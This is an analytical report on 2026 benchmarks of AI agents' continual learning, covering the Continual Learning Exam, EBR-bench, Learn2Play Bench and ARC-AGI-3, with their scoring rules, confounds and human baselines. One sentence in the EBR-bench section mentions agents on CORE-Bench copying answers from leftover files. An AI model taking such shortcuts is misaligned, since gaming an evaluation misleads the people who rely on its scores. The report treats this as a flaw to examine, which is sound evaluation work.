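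The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, takes its tasks from people's jobs. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders", each with five assignments, or levels, for the same role. The 600 levels cover 89 roles in 12 fields, including finance, healthcare, engineering and law. They come with almost 24,000 files and 19 simulated applications, such as email, Slack and GitHub. Changes the agent makes in an application remain for the rest of the ladder.

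In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip contains an old version of an open-source processor core.

1. The agent compares the old core with the latest version and lists the bug fixes that affect the team's chip.
2. It uses that list to explain why a counter on the chip gives wrong readings, and measures the errors in a simulation.
3. It adapts the fixes to the old core and reruns every test from level 2.
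4. It prepares the patched core for a security review, without breaking the patches from level 3.
5. It writes notices of known faults for customers who own two older products, rerunning tests from levels 2 and 4.

Each level has a checklist, and the agent passes only if it satisfies every item. The checklists average 19 items at level 1 and 37 at level 5. If the agent runs out of submissions before passing a level, the ladder ends, and the levels it hasn't reached count as failures. The harness keeps its notes and other stored state across all 120 ladders, while the model's weights stay fixed.

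The exam tested 17 combinations of model and harness under two rules. Under the first, an agent could submit once per level and received no diagnostic feedback. Under the second, an agent whose first submission failed was told which broad category of the checklist it had failed, and could revise and resubmit. The table shows seven of the 17 combinations.

| System | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, two submissions | Ladders finished, two submissions |
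|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hermes-Agent | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Hermes-Agent | 25.7% | 26.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 of the 120 ladders. The second submission raised the scores of 16 of the 17 systems, with a median gain of 5.3 points. Sonnet 5 gained the most, 13.2 points, and finished 23 ladders instead of 8.

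Two systems that pass the same share of levels can finish quite different numbers of ladders. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both passed 33.2% of the levels, but Sol finished 21 ladders and Terra 15. Qwen3.8-Max passed level 1 in 74% of the ladders, well above the median of 62.5%, but finished only three.

### What the completion rates contain

The rule that ends a ladder after a failure has a large effect on these scores. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has an 80% chance of passing any level it attempts. It will pass level 1 in 80% of the ladders, level 2 in 64% and level 5 in 33%, and its completion rate will be 54%. Someone who saw only the falling pass rates might think that the agent was forgetting or that the later levels were harder.

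The published pass rates let us separate failed levels from unreached ones. With two submissions, Opus 5 attempted 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286, or 76%. Its exam score is only 47.7% because the other 314 levels all count as failures, although the agent failed 92 of them and never reached the other 222. The score therefore doesn't mean that the agent fails more than half of the levels it tries. The 76% isn't a fair estimate for the whole exam either, since the ladders that ended early may have been the hardest ones.

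The same rule makes the effect of feedback hard to interpret. With feedback, Sonnet 5's pass rate rose by 9.2 points at level 1 and 16.7 points at level 4. The larger gain at level 4 could mean that the agent applied lessons from its early corrections, or that more ladders reached that level.

Survival isn't the whole explanation, because Sonnet 5 also passed level 4 more often once it got there. With one submission, it reached level 4 in 24 ladders and passed it in 10 of them (42%). With two, it reached level 4 in 41 ladders and passed it in 30 of them (73%). But the agent also had a second submission at level 4, so it could have improved this much without using anything from levels 1 to 3.

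A bigger problem is that the exam has no stateless run, in which the harness is reset before each ladder. The exam's designers acknowledge the need for one. Without it, a completion rate reflects both what the agent learned and the skill it started with. Opus 5 may have the highest score because it learns well from earlier assignments, or simply because it was already better at professional work.

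Even the suggested reset would capture only part of the learning, since an agent could still learn from level 1 to level 5 within a ladder. In 88 of the 120 ladders, at least one later level refers to files from an earlier level, so an agent with no memory could open those files and benefit from its earlier work. A tester would have to decide whether that counts as learning or as part of the assignment.

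Strict grading adds some noise. The designers compared their automatic grader with human graders on 732 checklist items and found 96.9% agreement. That is good for a single item, but an agent must satisfy all of them. If the grader wrongly rejected just 1% of items, independently, it would fail a perfect submission 24% of the time on a checklist of average length (27 items) and 31% of the time on a level 5 checklist of 37 items. Real errors probably cluster in a few badly worded items, so fewer perfect submissions would fail. The agreement figure also doesn't show how many of the disagreements were wrongful rejections. The submissions in this check averaged only 12 items each, so it is weaker evidence about the longest checklists.

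Each system also took the exam only once under each rule, with the ladders in a fixed order, so the results don't show how much a score would vary from run to run. For Opus 5, the second submission raised the number of finished ladders from 24 to 28, a difference small enough to be luck. The order effects that Ye and colleagues found on WebArena could easily occur here too.

### Control against realism

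The two benchmarks answer different questions, and their headline percentages shouldn't appear side by side without an explanation.

| | Continual Learning Bench | Continual Learning Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 6 series of 12 to 120 tasks | 120 ladders of 5 levels |
| Source of difficulty | Mostly facts and rules that the agent has to discover | Professional skill, plus knowledge from earlier levels |
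| Comparison without memory | On every task | None |
| Runs per system | Five with memory, one without | One under each submission rule |
| After a failed task | The next task follows | The ladder ends |
| Best result | 25.4% of headroom gained | 47.7% of levels passed |

Only Continual Learning Bench measures learning as a gain, and it reports a gain of 25.4%. An agent that was excellent at every task but learned nothing would have a gain of zero, yet it could do very well on the Continual Learning Exam.

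There is a reasonable case for the exam giving up this control, since work rarely arrives as 40 questions of the same kind. Office workers use what they learned on one assignment to do a different one, and they deal with messy files, colleagues' preferences, and software that still contains last week's changes. The professionals who wrote the ladders based them on their own work and used real files, including duplicates and contradictions. The exam also requires agents to carry over several kinds of knowledge, including how to use a tool, what a client prefers, and which approach failed last time. A benchmark with one hidden rule per series can miss an agent's failure to combine these.

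Ending the ladder after a failure is also partly justified. A chip team can't send out a patched core if the patches don't work, and an agent that failed to produce them has nothing to submit for the security review. A company that wants to hand over a whole project to an agent would care more about the number of finished ladders than about any measure of learning. Continual Learning Bench is less artificial than this contrast suggests, since it uses real bug reports and product reviews, but its furniture retailer and its disease are invented.

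Testers could get much of the control without giving up the realism. The exam already allows a run to start at any level, using files its designers prepared to replace the earlier work. A tester could have an agent attempt all 600 levels this way, resetting the harness before each one, and then repeat the run with its memory intact. Both runs would use the same prepared files, so the difference in their results would be the gain from memory, and no level would count as a failure because the agent hadn't reached it. Opus 5 attempted 349 levels, with one submission each, at a cost of $411. At that rate, a run of all 600 would cost about $700, and probably somewhat more because the later levels are longer.

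## Repeated play of unfamiliar games

A professional assignment draws on so much knowledge from training that a tester can't easily tell what the agent learned while doing it. An unfamiliar game makes this easier. The agent can replay it many times from the same starting position, and if the game is missing from its training data, any lasting improvement has to come from playing. Two benchmarks from 2026 use this design. Epoch AI's EBR-bench uses one long board game, and Learn2Play Bench uses 20 short invented games.

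### Why the game should be obscure

Slay the Spire, a popular video game almost ten years old, shows the problem with using well-known games to measure learning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The improvement came from new models, not from practice, and all of the models know a lot about the game from training. Epoch AI's researchers therefore also had them play the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The two rates aren't comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but Astra's skill evidently doesn't depend only on what people have written about the original.

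Earthborne Rangers, the game in EBR-bench, is much less familiar. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, and nearly everything happens through text on cards, so a weakness with images is unlikely to explain a low score. To succeed, the player must choose good cards before the game and make good decisions every turn. Epoch AI uses only the first five in-game days of a campaign that can last 25, but one playthrough still takes an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens.

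The agents start with the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards and a map, and they can keep notes. Those notes are the only way they can retain specific facts when the harness compacts the context. They have to find out for themselves which actions count towards the 21 scored objectives and which strategies achieve those objectives.

### Flat scores in July 2026

The first results were clearly negative. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports runs of up to 30 playthroughs by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents knew that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count, so in a run of 30 they could use the first 24 to experiment. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than models from a year earlier, but only because their scores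 started higher.

The records of play suggest two reasons. One is that "fatigue", the game's version of damage, removes cards from the player's deck. The in-game day ends when the deck is empty, so a careless player has less time to make progress.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

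These figures fit the formula rounds = 24 / (1 + fatigue), as if each round used up one card from a 24-card deck plus the cards lost to fatigue. An agent that cut its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.1 would play 11.4 rounds a day instead of 7.7. The agents had 30 playthroughs to notice this, but they kept pursuing objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that caused the fatigue.

The other reason is that the agents tried few strategies. A player builds a deck around one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which makes 32 basic types. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each agent used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some used one type in all of them. Newer models didn't try more types, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many as Opus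 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones, which wasted a sixth of its practice.

Epoch AI also gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide raised scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, which shows that the agents' own notes lacked useful information. But the agents still finished far below the expert, so better notes alone wouldn't have been enough. Epoch AI later wrote a more specific guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, and found a larger effect.

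These results came from only one to three runs per model, in a simple harness. In informal trials, using code execution, Claude Code or Codex made no significant difference. The results are reasonable evidence that these models didn't learn much in this set-up, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have learned in any set-up.

### Human players and an outside audit

A single expert is a poor standard of comparison, so between mid-July and mid-August Epoch AI recruited 15 people from the benchmark makers' networks. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for a score of 10 or more and 50% for 15 or more. They saw the same information as the agents, in an interface that was slightly easier to use. Epoch AI excluded two people who dropped out early. The best of the remaining 13 achieved all 21 objectives.

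The thirteen people came from the benchmark designers' networks, so they aren't a representative sample of the public. If the two who left were doing badly, excluding them also raised the average. Participants could stop before the tenth playthrough if they declared in advance that their next two would be scored. This was sensible given the hours involved, but it let people choose to be scored when they felt ready, which agents couldn't do.

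At the end of July, the auditing company Generality Labs reviewed the original version of the benchmark under a contract with Epoch AI. It praised the game as a test of play, but concluded that as a test of continual learning the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up didn't bring out all the learning the models were capable of. The auditors saw agents fill their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies and leave contradictions in them.

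Epoch AI declined suggestions to make agents reorganise their notes regularly, warn them before each compaction, time compactions to fall at natural breaks in the game, use one compaction method for every model, and allow many more playthroughs. It wanted to measure whether a model organises its own notes and copes with compaction unprompted, and it preferred the compaction methods that customers use. It had tried runs of 18 playthroughs and found that they added a lot of cost and little learning. It conceded that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

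A company that plans to use an agent as sold needs Epoch AI's version, while a researcher who wants to know whether a model can learn at all needs the auditors' version. Epoch AI's own data suggest the difference in results could be large. In August it compared two limits on how much text may accumulate before compaction. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Those changes equal 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, about as much as most frontier models later gained from practice.

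### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

In September, GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped. It reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page of Benjamin Ou's reports. It did this by exploiting one card that let it skip much of the game, including managing fatigue and traveling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it was, but the best human player had also discovered this.

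On 22 September Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from all the reference material. It said it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". It also ran several other leading models without the card and found no significant change in their scores, so their older results should remain roughly comparable.

Astra's use of the card was legal play, unlike the shortcuts in CORE-Bench that let agents copy answers from leftover files, but it may not show learning. If Astra tried the card in one playthrough, saw how well it worked and built later decks around it, then it learned from experience. However, the text of every card was available from the start, so a strong enough model could also have spotted the combination by reading, before it had played at all. Either way, the agent could get a high score. Epoch AI's comparison of long and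 short runs can distinguish the two cases, because an agent that finds the trick by reading will use it in both kinds of run, and its learning score will be close to zero.

The better argument for the ban is that, without it, a perfect score would depend on discovering one trick. Once an agent has the trick, it reaches 21 out of 21, so the benchmark can't detect whether it also learns to manage fatigue or choose better routes.

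The ban also has drawbacks. Epoch AI changed the rules after seeing which model benefited, and designers who remove every strategy that works too well will tend to handicap the most inventive agents. The ban also made the comparison with people less fair. The human participants finished in mid-August, when the card was still legal, and the best player among them relied on it. Agents now play without the card, but their scores appear on the same chart as that player's. Epoch AI still plans to run new models with the card as a side experiment, and publishing both results for every model would address most of these objections.

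The September update also added a harness in which a head agent can pass games to as many as four subagents. Epoch AI had seen single agents repeat the same strategies and was curious whether several agents working at once would explore more strategies. The scored playthroughs stay locked until all practice is finished. The leaderboard still uses single agents.

### Gains from practice by late 2026

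At the time of the audit, learning scores on EBR-bench were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, a gain of almost a quarter of the maximum score. Other frontier models gained between two and three objectives. According to Epoch AI, more capable models have also been taking better notes.

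Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, the newest result, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 isn't among them, so its gain of five objectives probably depended on the setting. The title's "almost as much" is a loose comparison, because Epoch AI calculates the human and AI figures differently. Still, the July headline no longer describes the best models, less than half a year after Epoch AI published it.

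Some of the change may come from revisions to the benchmark. After 21 August, the instructions made it clearer that agents were responsible for discovering the scored objectives, and on 27 August Epoch AI fixed a bug in the game's software. Both revisions apply to long and short runs alike, so neither automatically creates a gain, but an instruction to look for objectives probably helps an agent with eight practice playthroughs more than it helps an agent with none. Each of the newer experiments also has only five runs per model, so a difference of about one objective between models could easily be luck.

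EBR-bench uses a single game, and the ban shows how much one feature of a game can matter. Using more games makes the result depend less on any one of them.

### Twenty invented games

In Poisoner, one of the games in Learn2Play Bench (October 2026), the agent serves dishes to a king and has to work out his tastes from what he accepts. In GemForge, the agent combines ingredients to find recipes for valuable gems. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a failure isn't due to chance and the agent can learn from it.

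Li and colleagues tested eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness that lets a model write files and run programs. Each model played every game in three trials and could carry experience between episodes but not between trials. A trial lasted five episodes for most games and ten for the five hardest, which counted three times as much. In the table, the peak is the best episode score in each trial, averaged over trials, and all scores are percentages of the game's reference score.

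| Model in OpenCode | Peak | Average | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 |
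| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Opus 5.5 scored highest and Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the best performer isn't necessarily the best learner, which may be true, but the difference in improvement between these two models is too small to establish it. Given the variation between trials, the 2.2-point difference in their learning gains is only about 0.6 standard errors, while the 9.9-point difference in their average scores is about 4.4.

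Qwen also had more room to improve. If each model's scores rose fairly evenly, Opus 5.5 started at about 50 and Qwen at about 39. On that assumption, Opus 5.5 gained roughly 46% of its headroom and Qwen 41%, which reverses their order by raw gain. Across the eleven models, those with higher scores also tended to gain more. In the early experiments on task sequences, starting score and gain were only weakly related. Some of the relation here is automatic, because a model that learns more in the early episodes has a higher average score.

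Peak scores also need care, since retries alone can raise them. In a simpler harness that erased everything between episodes, Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 and peaked at 53.4.

The harness mattered about as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5's peak rose from 74.5 in OpenCode to 81.8 in Claude Code, and its learning gain rose from 21.3 to 27.1, the largest in the study, ahead of Qwen's. Claude Code also cost about a quarter as much per episode. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex. Li and colleagues suggest that developers train models in their own harnesses and adapt the harnesses to the models.

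With Kimi K3 and Opus 5, OpenCode still did better than six simpler set-ups. With GPT-5 Mini it did worse than all six, with a peak of 34.0 compared with 48.7 for the set-up that erased everything between episodes. A flexible harness may require a model that can decide when to review its notes or write a program. GPT-5 Mini nevertheless improved more in OpenCode than in any of the six.

### How agents stopped learning

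An agent can stop improving when it draws too broad a rule from one failure. In one game log, an agent playing GemForge used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each episode. The agent combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. The revised instructions then prohibited combining any gems of the two higher tiers, which ruled out many combinations it hadn't tried. It scored 83 in each of the last three episodes, out of an attainable 791.

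An unprocessed history would at least have preserved the fact that only one combination had failed. With Kimi K3, adding the full record of earlier episodes to the context did better on all four of the benchmark's measures than every method that summarised them into lessons or procedures. This advantage isn't general. With Opus 5, EvoTest had the highest peak of these methods, and ReasoningBank had the largest learning gain.

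OpenCode didn't prevent the same mistake. In one run, Opus 5 concluded after a failed combination that it should never combine third-tier gems. It then treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. It had found something that worked moderately well and stopped looking, the same pattern Epoch AI saw in the choice of decks.

Agents can also learn a rule without being able to use it well. In Haunted Inn, guests have to avoid certain rooms and certain neighbours. Opus 5 recorded these rules correctly but gave each guest the first safe room available, which left no safe room for the last guest. In the next episode, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests had also changed, so the better plan may not fully explain the increase.

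### The same rules in a new setting

An agent that replays an identical game can improve by memorising a list of moves. To test whether agents learn something more general, Li and colleagues change the visible situation between episodes in the "re-shuffled" half of the games but keep the underlying rule. In Poisoner, for instance, the king's tastes stay the same but the menu changes.

In three episodes of one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the list at all three banquets, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes, worked out that sourness didn't matter, and went on to test temperature and then saltiness. Only knowledge of which properties matter is useful with a new menu.

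As a control, Li and colleagues then repeated one situation for ten episodes in the same re-shuffled games. The table gives the learning slope, in points per episode, for seven models in OpenCode.

| Model | Same situation | Changing situation | Share of slope kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 | 52% |
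| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 | 48% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 | 113% |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when identical games were repeated, but second slowest when the situation changed. Much of what it learned apparently applied only to the particular situation it had played. Opus 5 kept most of its rate of improvement when the situation changed. A benchmark that only repeated identical games would have ranked Sonnet 5 as a better learner than Opus 5.

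In the game SynergyCorp, for example, the player has 30 actions to win over a series of bosses, and the objects on each boss's desk indicate what that boss likes. By the tenth episode of one trial, Opus 5 had learned which objects went with which preferences and scored 137, the full reference score. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent one action testing each new boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from the beginning and scored 67.

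The increase for Qwen can't mean that changing the situation made the games easier to learn. The slope understates very fast learning, which is more likely when the situation repeats, and Qwen's figures cover only nine of the ten games. The increase could also be noise. In the benchmark's main results, the standard errors of slopes on re-shuffled games ranged from about 0.6 to 1.2 points, so Sonnet 5's fall is clear, but the falls for Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could be chance.

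Rising difficulty is a less likely explanation for the falls. An Opus 5 agent without memory had a slope of −0.41 in changing situations and −0.49 in repeated ones, so the new situations don't seem to have become harder from one episode to the next.

### People and agents

Li and colleagues also had college students play the games, with 21 to 30 students per game. The students couldn't use AI or write code, and the highest scorers received extra pay. The paper correctly reports that the best people reached higher peaks than any agent, but this result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the people.

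| Players | Peak | Average | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| Top three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

For each game, the researchers picked the person with the highest peak score, then averaged those peaks across games. The "best person" is therefore a composite of up to 20 people, each chosen after the fact for the quantity in the first column. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 25 people will typically score about two standard deviations above average, even if they differ only by luck. The agents' peaks are averages over three trials, so they did not benefit from this selection.

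The average participant did much worse than the agents. Of the 31 agent configurations in the study, only GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode had a lower peak than the average for all participants. Even the agents that forgot everything between episodes did better. The results therefore support a claim about what some people can do in some of the games, not about people in general. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra played only in OpenCode, and they might have matched the best people if they had used their developers' own harnesses.

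In a smaller study from 2025, *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, eight human participants improved faster at semantic games than the models did, and the models' progress was less stable as they accumulated experience. Models have changed a great deal since then.

The differences in behaviour are more interesting than the ranking, but the evidence for them is limited. In the games that repeated exactly, the top three people varied their actions more between episodes than the agents did. The similarity between one episode's sequence of actions and the next averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. Li and colleagues interpret this as broader exploration by people. That interpretation fits what happened with the decks in EBR-bench, but some of the difference may be because people don't remember long sequences of moves exactly.

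People also seemed to recover better from setbacks. After an episode with a lower score, people set a new personal best in the next one in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for agents. Even if all of these cases were independent, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. The selection also favours people, because Li and colleagues chose them for their high peak scores, which a new record after a bad episode can produce. The agent cases came from every trial of six methods, one of which had no memory of the setback.

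Agents did better in games that required long sequences of steps or exact calculation. In Model Auditor, the player tests a machine with hidden rules and then predicts its output. Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the rules, later added a check that its solution was the only one possible, and scored 100 in both of those episodes. The two best human players tested the machine 17 to 40 times in each of the first two episodes, but hardly at all by the fourth. They may have become confident, bored or tired. An agent can keep investigating for as long as someone pays for it, which could be an advantage in learning even if it explores less imaginatively.

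### From games to work

Epoch AI argues that learning a game is a reasonable stand-in for learning a job because both involve figuring something out from scratch. In the game logs, agents turned one bad result into a general ban or settled for the first method that worked. These failures would hurt an agent in an office too.

Games are easier to learn from than most jobs. An episode ends with a score, and the player can then start again from the same position under the same rules. An employee may wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and by then the circumstances have changed. The re-shuffled games address only the change in circumstances. An agent that can't learn from a game's clear and immediate feedback will probably struggle at work, so a low learning score is much more informative than a high one.

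In October, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, giving them about as much background as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met the organisation's standards, and that the models struggled most with open-ended tasks requiring judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the newer models in a later round met the standard for an employee either.

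Fable 5.2 is one of the three models that improved substantially at the board game. The October test doesn't show that this learning failed to transfer, because the models had only one attempt at each task and the test measured what they could do without practice. Many new employees would also fall short on their first day. Epoch AI could test whether learning at the game predicts learning at work by giving each model a series of similar tasks with an editor's corrections, then comparing it with a fresh copy of itself on the final task. If the models that learn most from the game also learn most from the editor, the game is a useful substitute for this much more expensive experiment.

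An employer would also want to know how much experience the learning takes. Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours. EBR-bench and Learn2Play Bench measure experience in whole attempts, while ARC-AGI-3 measures it in single actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

Training models on games could make game scores a weaker guide to how well the models learn at work. Epoch AI thought in July that focused training could plausibly improve performance on games like the one in EBR-bench, and that AI companies hadn't made it a priority. If they train models on thousands of card games, EBR-bench scores may rise faster than the models' ability to learn a job. Some of the benefit could still carry over, as it did for the model that Froger and colleagues trained in long sessions.

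## A test of how efficiently agents learn new environments: ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Unlike EBR-bench, which gives an agent the rulebook before its first move, ARC-AGI-3 requires the agent to work out both the rules and the goal by acting. The agent's score depends on how few actions it needs.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark, a collection of small turn-based games called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

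The player must complete each game's levels in order. The first level is an easy tutorial that shows what the controls do, and random play sometimes completes it. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so a player that forgets what it learned at the start will struggle towards the end.

The designers tried to exclude anything a player could know in advance. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. The designers also checked that the games differed. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

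ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and reserves 55 more for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics. ARC Prize never puts results from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

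### The scoring rule

ARC Prize calls the score relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. An action is a move that affects the game, so reasoning and tool calls don't count. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

In the paper's example, a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100. The ratio of human to agent actions is 0.1, which is squared to give the agent a score of 1% for the level. An agent that needs 20 actions scores 25%, but would score 50% without squaring. ARC Prize squares the ratio to separate nearly human play more clearly from wasteful play.

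The 1% score in the example couldn't occur in an official test. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an agent after five times the human number of actions, which would be 50 here. A completed level therefore scores at least (1/5)², or 4%, and an uncompleted level scores zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, level l has weight l, and an agent that completes the first k levels scores

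E = min[(1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + … + n)]

Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and fails the last. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 32%. The first term in the formula limits an agent that completes four of the five levels to 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays them. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games.

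The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. It also lets an agent make up for a slightly slow level by playing others faster than the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the original cap of 1, a player could beat the baseline easily on nearly every level and still lose points for a single slow one. With the new cap, the paper's formula allows a level score of up to 1.15², or 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.

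### What an action count measures

In an unfamiliar game, each action gives the player some information, so the number of actions measures experience. An agent that finds the rule after five actions has learned from less experience than one that needs fifty. Comparing agents this way is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. ARC Prize also prefers counting actions because it penalises blind trial and error and applies equally to people and machines.

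The count, however, includes both the moves a player makes to find out how the game works and those it makes to carry out a solution. An agent that understands the rules at once but takes a roundabout route loses points just as a slow learner does. The paper estimates the fewest moves a fully informed player would need, and treats the difference between that number and the best first attempt as the number of moves spent on discovery. A score based on this difference would measure learning more directly than RHAE does.

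Prior knowledge also reduces the count, and only the novelty of the games guards against it.

RHAE doesn't account for computation or money. An agent can consider thousands of possible sequences between two moves without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra's highest-scoring run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 per session, or $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra therefore used experience efficiently but cost about 27 times as much per game as a human tester.

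### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the environments. An average person wouldn't solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official play records that the average tester scored 48%.

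The technology news site The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten players. ARC Prize soon replaced it, because early choices in these games can depend on luck, and a few lucky players could set a baseline that reasoning alone wouldn't reach. The new baseline is the upper median of the players who completed the level. If five people completed it, the baseline is the third-lowest number of actions. Players who gave up don't affect it, so an agent that scores 100% has matched a typical successful beginner.

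### From below 1% to 99.9%

Frontier models could hardly play the games at first. Under the revised rule, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. Under the original rule, Gemini had been first and Opus third, so the ranking among scores this low meant very little. OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models also stayed below 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

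Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a record of 30.2% on 24 July. At the start of September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets a model carry forward notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compact long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

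| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
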